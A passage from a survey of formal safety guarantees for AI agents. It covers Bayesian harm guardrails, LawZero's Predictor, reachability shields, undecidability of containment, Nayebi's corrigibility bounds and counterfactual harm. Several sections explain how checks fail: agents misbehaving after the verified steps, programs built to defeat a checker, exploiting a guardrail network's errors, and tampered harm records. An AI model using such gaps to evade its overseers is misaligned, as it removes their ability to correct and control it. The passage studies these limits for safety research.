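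The theorem assumes that the true world is among the agent's theories and that a program can check for E within the time and memory limits the designer set for those theories. The result about matching the mentor also requires the mentor's true policy to be among the agent's theories of the mentor, and real rewards to stay above some positive minimum. The theorem doesn't cover the mentor's actions, so the mentor has to avoid E too. The protection ends the first time E happens. If the mentor wipes one server and the agent then receives any reward above 0, that reward refutes the twin theory, and the theorem no longer covers the wiping of a second server.

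An agent pessimistic enough to avoid an unprecedented disaster will also avoid a harmless new action, such as moving files to a new storage system, if the action is about as simple to describe as the disaster. The agent still considers a world model in which the move turns out badly. The mentor can refute that model by making the move once, but somebody has to do this for each new kind of useful action.

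Pessimism may also discourage an agent from seizing control of its own reward, the problem that BoMAI's sealed room was meant to solve. Suppose the agent can't tell whether its reward is the number entered on a keyboard or the operators' real satisfaction. An ordinary agent might take over the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent would leave the keyboard alone, because it would expect a low reward from taking over if the operators' satisfaction is what counts. Cohen and Hutter make this argument informally and don't claim to have settled the matter.

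The agent needs far too much computation to run except with very simple sets of theories. Cohen and Hutter give an approximate algorithm that considers every possible history up to a fixed number of steps, which is 459 for a discount factor of 0.99 and an allowed error of 0.01. If each step has only 80 combinations of action, observation and reward, the algorithm has to examine more than 10⁸⁷³ histories under every plausible theory. They hope that approximations requiring less computation will keep the agent's good properties, but the theorems don't guarantee this.

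### A cautious estimate of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* applies the same kind of caution to a guardrail instead of a whole agent. The guardrail decides whether to reject an action by using the harm estimate from the single theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability.

For the folder, the products are 0.0007 for theory A, 0.0029 for B and 0.009 for C. C has the largest product, so the guardrail uses that theory and estimates the probability of harm at 90%. After one harmless deletion, the weights become about 0.708, 0.291 and 0.001. The product for C falls to 0.0009, so B now has the largest product and the estimate drops to 1%.

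The paper proves that this estimate eventually stays at or above the true probability of harm. It assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the theories make different predictions about them, and that the true theory is on a countable list with a weight above zero. Under these conditions, the true theory's weight eventually becomes and remains the largest. From then on, another theory can have a larger product only if it predicts a higher probability of harm.

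The calculation for the folder follows the paper's definition, but the guarantee doesn't yet apply. If C is the true theory, a first deletion is harmless 10% of the time. After a harmless deletion, the guardrail estimates the probability of harm at 1% when it is really 90%. This is consistent with the theorem because C doesn't have the largest weight, and the theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough. A second deletion would probably do harm and bring the estimate back to 90%, too late to prevent the harm to the second machine.

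### When earlier actions affect later evidence

An agent's observations usually depend on its earlier actions, so they aren't independent draws, and the true theory may then never gain the largest weight. But with probability at least 1 − δ, its weight never falls below δ times its initial value. The paper explains this by imagining a share whose price is 1 divided by the true theory's weight. The price never rises on average, so nobody can expect to profit by buying the share and waiting for its price to multiply.

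This leads to a simple bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every step, the true probability of harm is at most

(largest product of weight and harm probability)/(δ · p)

where p is the true theory's initial weight. For the folder, if δ is 0.05 and p could be as low as 0.01, the bound starts at 18, which is useless for a probability.

A stronger version uses a credible set, which contains every theory that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all heavier theories. If α is less than δ · p, the true theory stays in the set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever it is in the set, the highest harm probability given by any theory in the set is an upper bound on the true one. In the folder example, a δ of 0.05 requires an α below 0.0005.

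| Harmless deletions so far | Weighted average | Largest product | Credible set, α = 0.0004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 0.45% | 1% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.37% | 1% | 1% |

The credible set drops theory C after two harmless deletions. If C is true, the probability of two harmless deletions in a row is 1%, which is within the 5% that the bound allows.

### The exploding bandit

The paper tests these guardrails on a "bandit", a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards, like the levers of slot machines. The bandit has ten levers, each with a random list of ten features that are either present or absent. A lever's average reward is the number of features it shares with a hidden list of the same length, and each reward also includes random noise. If a reward exceeds a set limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so the levers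 with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous.

The agent has one theory for each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists and starts by giving them equal weight. It chooses levers for up to 25 steps, tending to pick those with high expected rewards, and the guardrail can reject any choice. The paper compares four kinds of guardrail over 10,000 episodes.

| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
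| Knows the true theory | Almost no explosions with a strict threshold, many with a threshold of 10% |
| Weighted average | No explosions with strict thresholds, frequent explosions with looser ones |
| Largest product | Very cautious |
| Credible set, α near 0 | Rejects almost everything, with few explosions and little reward |
| Credible set, α near 1 | Rejects little, with frequent explosions |

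With middling values of α, the credible set performed much like the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. A 95% guarantee in this problem requires an α below about 0.00005, which is at the very cautious end of the range. The experiment therefore shows that a designer can make an agent safer by making it more cautious, but not that the guarantee is worth the caution it requires.

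Even the guardrail that uses the true probability of harm can fail, because limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps is about 93%. To keep that chance below 5%, the designer would need a threshold of about 0.2% per action.

Another test measured how often the credible-set estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm. For larger values of α, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true harm probability of 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The good overall results came from less dangerous actions, so a guardrail's average accuracy is a poor guide to how it handles dangerous ones.

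### Missing theories, unseen harm and too much caution

The bandit agent always has the true theory on its list, but a real agent may not. Suppose deleting the folder causes harm 20% of the time, which none of the three theories predicts. With repeated trials, the agent will grow more confident in theory B, even though it is wrong, because its 1% fits the results better than 0.1% or 90%. The cautious estimate then settles at 1%, a twentieth of the true figure.

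The weights may also never settle. In an example from the *Bayesian Oracle* paper, a coin is fair, but the only two theories available are that it favours heads and that it favours tails, by the same amount. The weights swing between the two theories forever. If heads means harm and the theories give it probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the largest-product estimate is 10% whenever there have been at least two more tails than heads, although the true probability is 50%.

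A designer can include more theories to make it more likely that one of them is true. But with more theories, the true one usually starts with less weight, so α has to be smaller for the same guarantee. A smaller α keeps more false theories in the credible set, including ones that predict disaster from ordinary actions.

The folder example also depends on a dangerous trial. A guardrail with a threshold of 5% would reject the first deletion, so the harmless result that lowers the estimate would never occur. The agent needs safer evidence, such as a log of which programs open the folder. If the theories agree about everything except the harm, and nobody observes whether harm occurs, their relative weights never change. The guardrail then keeps rejecting the deletion whether or not theory C is true. The *Bayesian Oracle* paper assumes that some process supplies information about harm and leaves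 the design of that process to future work.

Records of harm can also be wrong. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another might predict when somebody records it. Both fit the data equally well while the records are accurate, so with a small enough α, the credible set probably contains both. If tampering with the records is harmful under the theory about real harm, the guardrail can try to prevent the first instance of it. After the first wrong record, the evidence favours the theory about records, even though the designer cares about real harm.

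When a guardrail rejects every action, somebody still has to decide what happens next. The bandit episode ends, but stopping has consequences for an agent steering a car. Cohen and Hutter's agent asks its mentor, which works if the mentor is available in time and knows what to do. The *Bayesian Oracle* paper lists excessive caution first among its open problems, and it too suggests using a mentor, who would demonstrate harmless behaviour.

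The other open problems mostly concern computation. Nobody can calculate exact weights for a realistic set of theories, and the guardrail must also find the most worrying plausible theory while an action waits for approval. The paper suggests training neural networks for both jobs. It also proposes learning what "harm" means from descriptions in ordinary language, and using partial theories because a complete account of the world would be too large. But a trained network makes mistakes, and the agent proposing actions might learn to exploit them. The bound would then need a correction for the network's errors, which nobody has yet derived.

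### LawZero's honest predictor

Yoshua Bengio, one of the paper's authors, launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system intended to predict events without goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which cites the harm bound, presents Scientist AI as a possible safer path. LawZero plans to use it as a guardrail that checks other AI systems' actions and history and blocks whatever it predicts will cause harm. In September 2026, TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reported that Canada was providing C$150 million for the project and Germany €100 million.

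*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes the core of the system, the Predictor, which estimates how probable a statement in ordinary language is, given its training data. This could avoid the need to write out complete theories or define harm in a formal language. As LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains, contested claims enter the data only as facts about who said what. If an engineer writes that a folder is unused, the data records that the engineer made this claim, and the Predictor has to estimate separately how likely it is to be true. The 2026 paper sets requirements for converting the data in this way but doesn't provide a finished algorithm.

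Training must also never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Otherwise it might learn to give answers that change events rather than describe them. The system can still predict those effects, and its guardrail uses the predictions to compare the log-odds of harm if the system answers with the log-odds if it stays silent. The guardrail withholds the answer if answering raises the log-odds by more than a threshold. Raising the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1% counts about the same as raising it from 50% to 91%, since both multiply the odds by about ten. Unlike a fixed limit on the probability of harm, this comparison accounts for the danger of doing nothing.

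To limit the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, the safety theorem sorts the Predictors that could exist before training into bands, according to how well they meet the training objective. If R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, and C is the most that training can multiply this share, the probability is at most

C · R

For illustration, a share of one in a billion and a factor of 1,000 would make the chance at most one in a million. The paper argues that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates, or very large ones, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards harmful effects. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the resulting chance as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. That summarises the theorem fairly, but the result depends mostly on the conditions,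 and a designer would need evidence about C and R for an actual network.

The argument is also weaker for harm that takes only one ordinary mistake. A single underestimate of the risk might be enough for an agent to get permission to wipe a server, and such errors are less rare than a long, coordinated deception would be. The paper does not cover deliberate misuse or honest errors caused by too little data or computing power, and it leaves the safety of larger agents that use the Predictor to other work.

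The guarantee has also changed since 2024. The earlier bound concerns the true probability of harm, whereas the new theorem measures danger by what the available evidence supports. For the folder, a perfectly honest Predictor would report the average of 1.3%, even if theory C is true and the real figure is 90%. The Predictor can answer conditional questions, so a designer could ask how likely harm would be if another program needed the folder, then apply the older, more cautious rule to the answers, but only if somebody had thought of theory C.

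## Computing the distance to a harmful state, and where no algorithm can

A designer who trusts a single model of the world doesn't have to weigh rival theories, and can treat closeness to harm as a literal distance. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, calculates it. The method starts with a harmful set, which contains every state that counts as harm. The signed distance l(x) is how far state x is from the edge of that set, positive outside it and negative inside. The value of a state is then

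V(x) = max over controls, min over disturbances, of the smallest l(x) along the path

The control is whatever the agent chooses, and the disturbance is whatever it can't choose, such as wind or a slippery surface. V(x) is therefore the closest the system comes to harm if the agent steers as well as possible and everything else goes as badly as possible. If V(x) is positive, the agent can stay out of the harmful set whatever happens. If it is negative, no way of steering guarantees that. (Relative reachability, despite its name, measures how many states an agent can still reach, not how near it is to harm.)

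Suppose a cart is rolling at 4 m/s towards a cliff 10 m away. A cart moving at speed v and braking at rate a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so at distance d

V = d − v²/(2a)

With braking of 1 m/s², the cart needs 8 m and stops 2 m short.

Few systems have such a tidy formula. A computer usually starts by setting V(x) to l(x) for every state, then repeatedly replaces it with

min( l(x), max over controls, min over disturbances, of V(next state) )

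The first pass takes account of harm one step ahead, the second pass of harm two steps ahead, and so on until the numbers stop changing.

The result can differ greatly from the present distance. The cart is 10 m from the cliff, but its value is only 2 m because it is moving. By contrast, the agent that is always one command away from wiping a server has a value that never falls to 0, because the best control is not to run the command. If the calculation also takes the minimum over controls, it shows how close the agent could come to harm by choosing badly.

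### Bounds on both sides

Suppose the designer knows only that the braking rate lies between 0.9 and 1.2 m/s². The cart then stops between 1.1 and 3.3 m short, so its worst-case distance is 1.1 m. For most systems nobody can calculate the reachable states exactly, but an approximation can still bound the distance if the designer knows whether it overestimates or underestimates them.

An overestimate contains every state the system can reach, and perhaps some that it can't, so the system never comes closer to harm than the nearest state in the overestimate. An underestimate, such as a single simulated run, contains only states the system can reach, so under some disturbance the system comes at least as close to harm as the nearest of those.

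| Calculation for the cart | Distance from the cliff |
|---|---|
| Overestimate, steps of 1 second | −1.0 m |
| Overestimate, steps of 0.5 seconds | 0.1 m |
| Overestimate, steps of 0.1 seconds | 0.9 m |
| Exact worst case | 1.1 m |
| Simulated run, braking at 0.95 m/s² | 1.6 m |
| Simulated run, braking at 1 m/s² | 2.0 m |

The overestimates assume that the cart keeps the speed it had at the start of each step throughout that step. With one-second steps, this raises a false alarm. With 0.1-second steps and the first simulated run, the designer knows that the worst-case distance is between 0.9 and 1.6 m, and more computation would narrow that range.

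Both bounds are proven only for the model. If ice on the track reduces the cart's braking to 0.7 m/s², the cart needs 11.4 m to stop and goes over the edge. Shorter steps would not have revealed this, because the model does not include ice.

### Shields

A shield is a program that checks an agent's actions and blocks the dangerous ones. It can use the value by allowing an action only if V stays at or above 0 afterwards. Suppose the agent wants to let the cart roll before braking. Rolling for a quarter of a second leaves 9 m, and braking takes at most 8.9 m, so the shield allows it. Rolling for half a second leaves only 8 m, so the shield blocks it, even though the cart would still be two seconds from the edge. A shield that checked only for immediate harm would allow the longer delay and could then no longer guarantee that the cart stops in time.

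*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) tested this difference in a small artificial world. People ask for water, and a neural network has to serve each request within two steps, though it can earn reward by doing its own task instead. The water may be poisoned, and the network can replace it if it is. For each action, Balogh computes the lowest level of harm that the network can guarantee not to exceed, given the least favourable next states and its own best responses. The action's grade is one minus that level. The next table shows the grades when the water is poisoned and two steps remain.

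| Action | Grade for immediate effect | Grade for what remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Give the water | 0 | 0 |
| Do the fast version of its own task | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Do its own task | 1 | 0.2 |
| Replace the water | 1 | 1 |

Doing its own task harms nobody at that moment but leaves the network too little time to help safely. The veto permits only actions with a grade of at least 0.5, so the network has to replace the water. If no action reaches 0.5, the veto permits only those with the highest grade, because refusing every action would leave the network with nothing to do.

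Networks with this protection caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. They made the same decisions as a conventional shield that looks ahead, but a version without lookahead allowed avoidable failures. Balogh also shows that a veto holds however large the network's own reward becomes. A fixed penalty works only if that reward has a maximum and the penalty is large enough. The same condition applies to the impact penalties discussed earlier.

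These results depend on a correct model of what follows each action and on a definition of harm that Balogh wrote by hand. Both are easy to provide for poisoned water in a finite world, so the experiment is better evidence that looking ahead helps than that the method would work outside such a world.

### Probabilities instead of distances

Worst-case analysis is too strict for some systems. If any command has a tiny chance of destroying a server, the worst disturbance always destroys it, and every plan looks equally bad. In a Markov decision process, the designer can calculate the probability of harm instead. Let p(s) be the probability of ever reaching a harmful state from state s. It is 1 if s is already harmful, and otherwise

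p(s) = min over actions of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′. This gives the lowest risk any policy can achieve, and replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the highest.

Suppose an agent has to keep running one of two scripts until a full disk has space again.

| Script | Fixes the disk | Leaves it full | Destroys the server |
|---|---|---|---|
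| Fast | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Careful | 0.50 | 0.498 | 0.002 |

If an agent always uses the fast script, its risk p satisfies p = 0.01 + 0.09p, so p is about 1.1%. If it always uses the careful script, p = 0.002 + 0.498p, so p is about 0.4%. The careful script is five times safer per run, but it takes about two runs on average, so it is less than three times safer overall. Every policy, including one that switches scripts at random, has a risk between 0.4% and 1.1%.

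These bounds are only as accurate as the probabilities in the table. If the fast script actually destroys the server 2% of the time and fixes the disk 89% of the time, the upper bound becomes 2.2%. A designer who doubts the table has to go back to comparing different models of the world.

### The cost of more variables

The cart has two variables, distance and speed. A drone has about twelve, for its position, its orientation and the rates at which both change. If a computer divides each variable into 100 values, the cart has 10,000 possible states and the drone has about 10^24.

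| Variables | States | One pass at a billion states per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 10 microseconds |
| 4 | 100 million | 0.1 seconds |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 17 minutes |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 32 million years |

One solution is to group states that call for the same decision. Balogh describes every situation and action in the water world with one of 27 roles, which ignore people's names and work equally well for two people or a hundred. But a grouping can leave out details that affect the decision. Balogh found that in variants with two requests or a finite stock, the 27 roles no longer separated cases that need different decisions.

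Another solution is to train a neural network to estimate the value. *From Refusal to Recovery*, the 2025 paper that applied control theory to AI guardrails, does this for language-model agents, using an AI model's internal representation of the situation. Its guardrail replaces a risky action with a safer one instead of only refusing. The tests took place in simulated driving and online commerce. Using a trained network avoids the impossible grid but gives up the proof, because the network may overestimate the distance to harm as easily as underestimate it.

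For language, somebody has to choose a score to stand in for l(x), because nothing measures how close an email is to fraud the way a tape measure gives the cart's distance to a cliff. An error in that score carries through to every value calculated from it.

### Why no algorithm works for every program

All these calculations need a finite model or a convenient formula. An agent that writes and runs its own programs may have neither, and this limits what can be calculated, no matter how fast the computer is.

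This limit comes from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm answers it correctly for every program. If an algorithm D did, somebody could write a program G that runs D on G's own code and then does the opposite of what D predicts. G would run forever if D predicted that it would stop, and would stop if D predicted that it would run forever, so D would be wrong about G in both cases.

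*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever does harm. For any program T, one can construct a second program that first runs T, sealed off from the outside world, and then carries out a harmful action. This second program does harm if and only if T stops. An algorithm that could decide whether any given program ever does harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

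The same construction shows that no algorithm can give useful bounds on the probability of harm for every program. The combined program's probability of harm is 1 if T stops and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an algorithm always finished and always gave correct lower and upper bounds less than 1 apart. A range that narrow can't contain both 0 and 1, so the bounds would reveal whether T stops. Any algorithm that is always correct must therefore sometimes either fail to finish or return bounds of 0 and 1.

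A tester can compute a lower bound on the probability that a program will ever do harm by simulating it for longer and longer and calculating the probability that it has done harm so far. This bound rises towards the true probability for every program. No procedure can bring the upper bound down to the true probability for every program, because the two procedures together would solve the halting problem.

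Pérez-Acle (2026) also points out, in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, that a record of a program doing something forbidden proves it is unsafe, but a record of good behaviour so far doesn't show what it will do next. One of his examples is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and does something forbidden if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Tests of up to a million steps found nothing wrong with it, but it is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or disproved since the 18th century.

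For some rules, there are both compliant and violating cases that evidence can't settle. Suppose a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it receives. If one report is shorter than the other, the program may have leaked the secret, or it may only be running more slowly on the input that produced the shorter report.

### Why particular designs remain provable

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any person. They assume that such a machine could run any program on any input, so containing it would require checking every program. They concede that approximate checks with a small error rate are possible.

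CSER, a centre at Cambridge that studies existential risk, objects in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that developers need to check particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No general method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. CSER also argues that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This seems right. Developers can prove that a script that empties one named folder and then stops will never touch the shared server, despite the halting problem.

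*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, a 2024 paper on machines that always halt, similarly concludes that if a design is certain to stop, a computer can in principle check whether it has the required properties. The paper stresses that such a design may still fail the check.

A gatekeeper can also approve only programs that come with a proof of safety. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, a system that checks small programs before they run inside an operating system's kernel and admits only those it can prove safe. But every sound gatekeeper of this kind rejects some safe programs. One example is a program that searches for the gatekeeper's proof of its own safety and does something forbidden if it finds one. A sound gatekeeper can never approve this program, so the search never succeeds and the program is harmless.

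Such programs are rare unless somebody sets out to write them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across programs of all lengths, tests of 128 steps or more missed none. But in a separate experiment using programs written to defeat a particular checker, every checker that took a shortcut failed every time. Random programs are probably a poor guide to the code a capable agent would write if it had a reason to get past the gatekeeper.

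### Time limits and systems that change

With a time limit, the question becomes decidable, because the checker can run the program until the limit. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can do much better in the worst case. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to do this, its answer is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore use nearly all the time allowed on at least one program, so in the worst case it saves little time over running every program in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden action.

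A machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states, so it must repeat itself after at most that many steps, and everything about its future is decidable in principle. This helps little in practice, because even with only 100 bits, a checker working at a billion steps a second could need about 40 trillion years.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that even if somebody proves a system is safe today, no algorithm can tell in every case whether it will remain safe after it modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only systems that have stopped changing in any meaningful way can have a lasting safety certificate, and that appointing a second general AI as supervisor moves the problem to the supervisor.

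CSER's reply works here too, since a designer can restrict which modifications the system may make. In Balogh's network, a procedure tests after each proposed learning step whether the network can still recover the required judgements about harm by a set margin, and rejects the step if it can't. Balogh proves that any number of accepted steps preserves the certified decisions. So a system can continue to learn and keep its certificate, provided that it can't alter whatever performs the test. The proof covers a finite list of judgements, and a general AI would need a much longer list.

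### A design with five ranked objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a bound for a particular design. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent has five objectives, from the most important to the least:

1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off-switch working.
3. Say only what is true.
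4. Avoid changing what the agent could achieve, using a version of attainable utility preservation for agents that can't see the whole state of the world.
5. Do the task.

In each round, the agent can act at once and bypass the off-switch, wait for approval, or shut itself down. The first objective gives 1 for waiting and −1 for either alternative. The agent maximises a weighted sum of all five objectives, with weights far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for violating a higher-ranked one. If the task is worth between −1 and 1, for example, weights of 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are enough. Nayebi proves that, with such weights, the best policy in a single round always waits, tells the truth and keeps its impact at the minimum.

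A trained agent will have learned these objectives imperfectly and won't find the best policy exactly. For one round, Nayebi proves that the probability of failure is at most

C · (planning error + 4 · learning error)

where failure means acting without approval, shutting down unprompted, lying or having more than the minimum impact. C depends on three safety margins set by the weights. With the weights above, the margins are 3, 3 and at most 1, so C is at least 1/3 + 1/3 + 1, or 1.67. If both errors are 0.01, the best available bound is about 8.3%.

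The learning error is the largest error a neural network makes in any situation. Testing the network on examples can't establish this maximum, because a network that is accurate almost everywhere could still have a large error in the one situation that matters.

The bound gets much worse over several rounds. With a discount factor of γ and T rounds, it is proportional to

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹

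This is because a late failure reduces the agent's discounted total only slightly, so even a nearly optimal agent may fail late. The theorem also requires each safety margin to exceed the largest possible change in later rewards. Nayebi says that suitable weights exist only if γ is below 1/3 at best, but γ must actually be below 1/9, because the smallest margin is at most the fourth weight, while the first four weights add up to more than four times that weight.

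Suppose γ is 0.05, the weights are 2.1, 1.2, 1.1, 1 and 0.01, and the combined planning and learning error is one in a million.

| Rounds | Upper bound on the probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 5 | above 100% |

An agent with this discount factor values a reward two rounds away at 1/400 of the same reward now. For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests limiting the size of the rewards, but doesn't derive the resulting bound. We can therefore learn little from the theorem about agents that work on long tasks.

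A second bound covers gradual loss of human control, measured from 0 to 1. If none of the failures above occurs, the probability that this loss ever exceeds λ during T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/(2T)). For λ = 0.5 and 100 rounds, the bound is 99.9%, so it gives almost no protection against losing more than half of human control.

A corrigible agent can still do harm. In Nayebi's example, the agent always waits for approval, the person always approves, and every action does damage. To show that the agent benefits people on average, he has to assume that the person refuses whenever the expected result is worse than shutting down. The first objective doesn't protect an owner who approves wiping the server without reading the request.

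### Checking a fixed number of steps

Nayebi also considers agents that an attacker may have modified. The halting construction applies to them too, so no algorithm can decide for every modified agent whether it will ever violate corrigibility. Adding an oversight method such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge, doesn't make the question decidable.

In Nayebi's alternative, a verifier runs the agent many times, each for a fixed number of steps, and estimates how often the agent violates corrigibility. The time this takes grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. The method also adds noise to each result to protect private data.

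The stated goal is to recognise agents whose probability of violation within those steps is exactly 0. But the test passes an agent if its estimated rate is below 1/4. An agent that disables its off-switch in one run out of ten would usually pass, so passing doesn't show that a violation is impossible. A stricter threshold would help, but sampling still can't distinguish a probability of 0 from a very small one. With no noise, it takes about three million runs without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

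An agent can also wait to misbehave until after the steps a verifier checks. A check of the first 1,000 steps cannot rule out misbehavior on step 1,001 unless the agent shuts down before then or a further proof covers the later steps.

### Guaranteed safe AI and the missing model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general programme for building systems with proofs of safety. Each system needs a mathematical model of how it affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The undecidability results don't rule out this programme, because the verifier can reject any system for which it finds no proof.

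A stronger objection is that nobody has an adequate model of the world. Alfonseca and colleagues make a version of it, pointing out that formal verification works for restricted programs and inputs, such as train scheduling, whereas people want very capable AI to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. CSER answers that engineers have verified complex software, including an operating system. But a proof that an operating system works as designed doesn't show what people will do with it, and CSER itself accepts that an AI's consequences may be very hard to predict in practice.

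The model needn't be exact, because an overestimate of what can happen still gives a valid upper bound on harm, as it did for the cart. But a more cautious model rules out more useful actions. If braking is at least 0.9 m/s², the cart can safely travel at up to 4.2 m/s when it is 10 m from the cliff. If the designer allows for ice and assumes only 0.5 m/s², the limit falls to 3.2 m/s. For an agent that sends emails, a model that includes everything the recipients might do would include some disaster after almost any message, so the verifier would reject nearly every plan.

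The programme therefore looks most promising where the harm occurs inside a system that people built and understand. Proving that a script deletes nothing outside one temporary folder requires only a model of the file system, and demanding such a proof could have saved Guillemot's home directory. That model isn't enough to determine whether somebody still needs a file inside the folder, because that depends on people.

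## What an agent's behaviour reveals about the harm it may do

A designer without an adequate model of the world can still observe an agent's behaviour and try to infer how much harm it does. These observations show what followed each decision, but not what would have followed a different one. For example, if a patient dies after taking a drug, either the drug or the disease may have killed her, and the decision to treat her did harm only if the drug did.

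### Harm as a comparison

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, build this comparison into their definition. An action harms somebody to the extent that they would have been better off under a default action, such as no treatment:

harm = max(0, utility under the default − actual utility)

Benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped, and expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default action. The default action plays the same role as the baseline in an impact measure, but it is used to compare levels of somebody's welfare rather than states of the world.

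Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A risky drug cures 80% and kills 20%.

| Drug | Patients who survive | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Risky | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Half of the patients the risky drug kills would have recovered without it, so its harm is 0.1. An agent that maximises survival has no reason to prefer either drug. Richens, Beard and Thompson subtract λ times the harm from the agent's utility, so the agent chooses the mild drug whenever λ is above 0.

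They applied this method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, using a dose-response model based on randomised trials. Utility was the reduction in symptoms, and the default was no drug. The dose with the largest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ at 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Accepting 0.2% less than the largest average effect halved the expected harm, and accepting 2% less cut it by 90%.

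Harm here means worse symptoms than the patient would have had without the drug, so these figures leave out side effects such as nausea. They also depend on the model's assumption that a patient's random variation in symptoms is the same at every dose. Trials can't check this, because no patient can take two different doses at the same time.

Penalising harm differs from penalising risk. In another example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade. If it is averse enough to risk, it cancels the investment, because it penalises market swings it didn't cause. An assistant that penalises harm relative to leaving the investment untouched never reduces Alice's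 expected return.

Richens, Beard and Thompson also prove that no objective based only on what happens can reliably replace the comparison. Such objectives include ordinary rewards, penalties for risk and ratings from human reviewers. For any of them, the way actions lead to outcomes can change so that the best-scoring action does more harm than another action that is at least as good for the user. This holds even if the designer retrains the agent after the change. The theorem requires only that the user cares enough about outcomes, but it doesn't show that such a change is likely or that the extra harm is large.

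### A rival definition

Measuring harm against a default gives an odd answer when something else would have done the same damage. Suppose an agent deletes a file one minute before a scheduled clean-up would have deleted it. The owner ends up no worse off than if the agent had done nothing, so the formula gives a harm of zero.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) instead defines harm in terms of causation. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes them to end up below a default level of welfare, when another action would have led to a better outcome. The companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), tests for causation by changing the action while holding some other facts as they actually were. In the example, the file was already gone, so the clean-up never deleted it. If we hold fixed that the clean-up didn't delete the file, the file survives when the agent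 leaves it alone. The agent therefore caused the loss and harmed the owner.

Richens, Beard and Thompson have a more complicated version of their measure for cases where the path to the outcome matters. In an appendix to *Counterfactual harm*, they object that the causal definition is too permissive, because it allows a choice of which facts to hold fixed, and that choice can make a harmless action count as harmful. They also point out that the definition is intractable except in simple models, so nobody could use it for the dose study.

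According to the same appendix, the two definitions almost agree if no other facts are held fixed. The causal definition then measures harm against whichever available action makes the harm largest, but counts it only when the outcome falls below the default level. The causal definition seems closer to how people assign blame for the deleted file, while the counterfactual one is easier to use before an agent acts.

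### What a trial can't show

Both definitions require knowledge that is hard to get. Suppose that half of patients recover untreated and 60% recover when treated. The treatment helps on average, but it may still harm some people, namely those who would have recovered only without it. Two very different populations would produce the same trial results:

| What happens to the patient | Least possible harm | Most possible harm |
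|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 50% | 10% |
| Recovers only if treated | 10% | 50% |
| Recovers only if untreated | 0% | 40% |
| Doesn't recover either way | 40% | 0% |

In both columns, 50% recover without treatment and 60% with it. The share of harmed patients can't be below 0, and the first column shows that 0 is possible. It can't be above 40% either, because every harmed patient is among the 40% who fail to recover when treated. The second column shows that 40% is possible too. In general, if P₀ is the share who recover untreated and P₁ the share who recover when treated,

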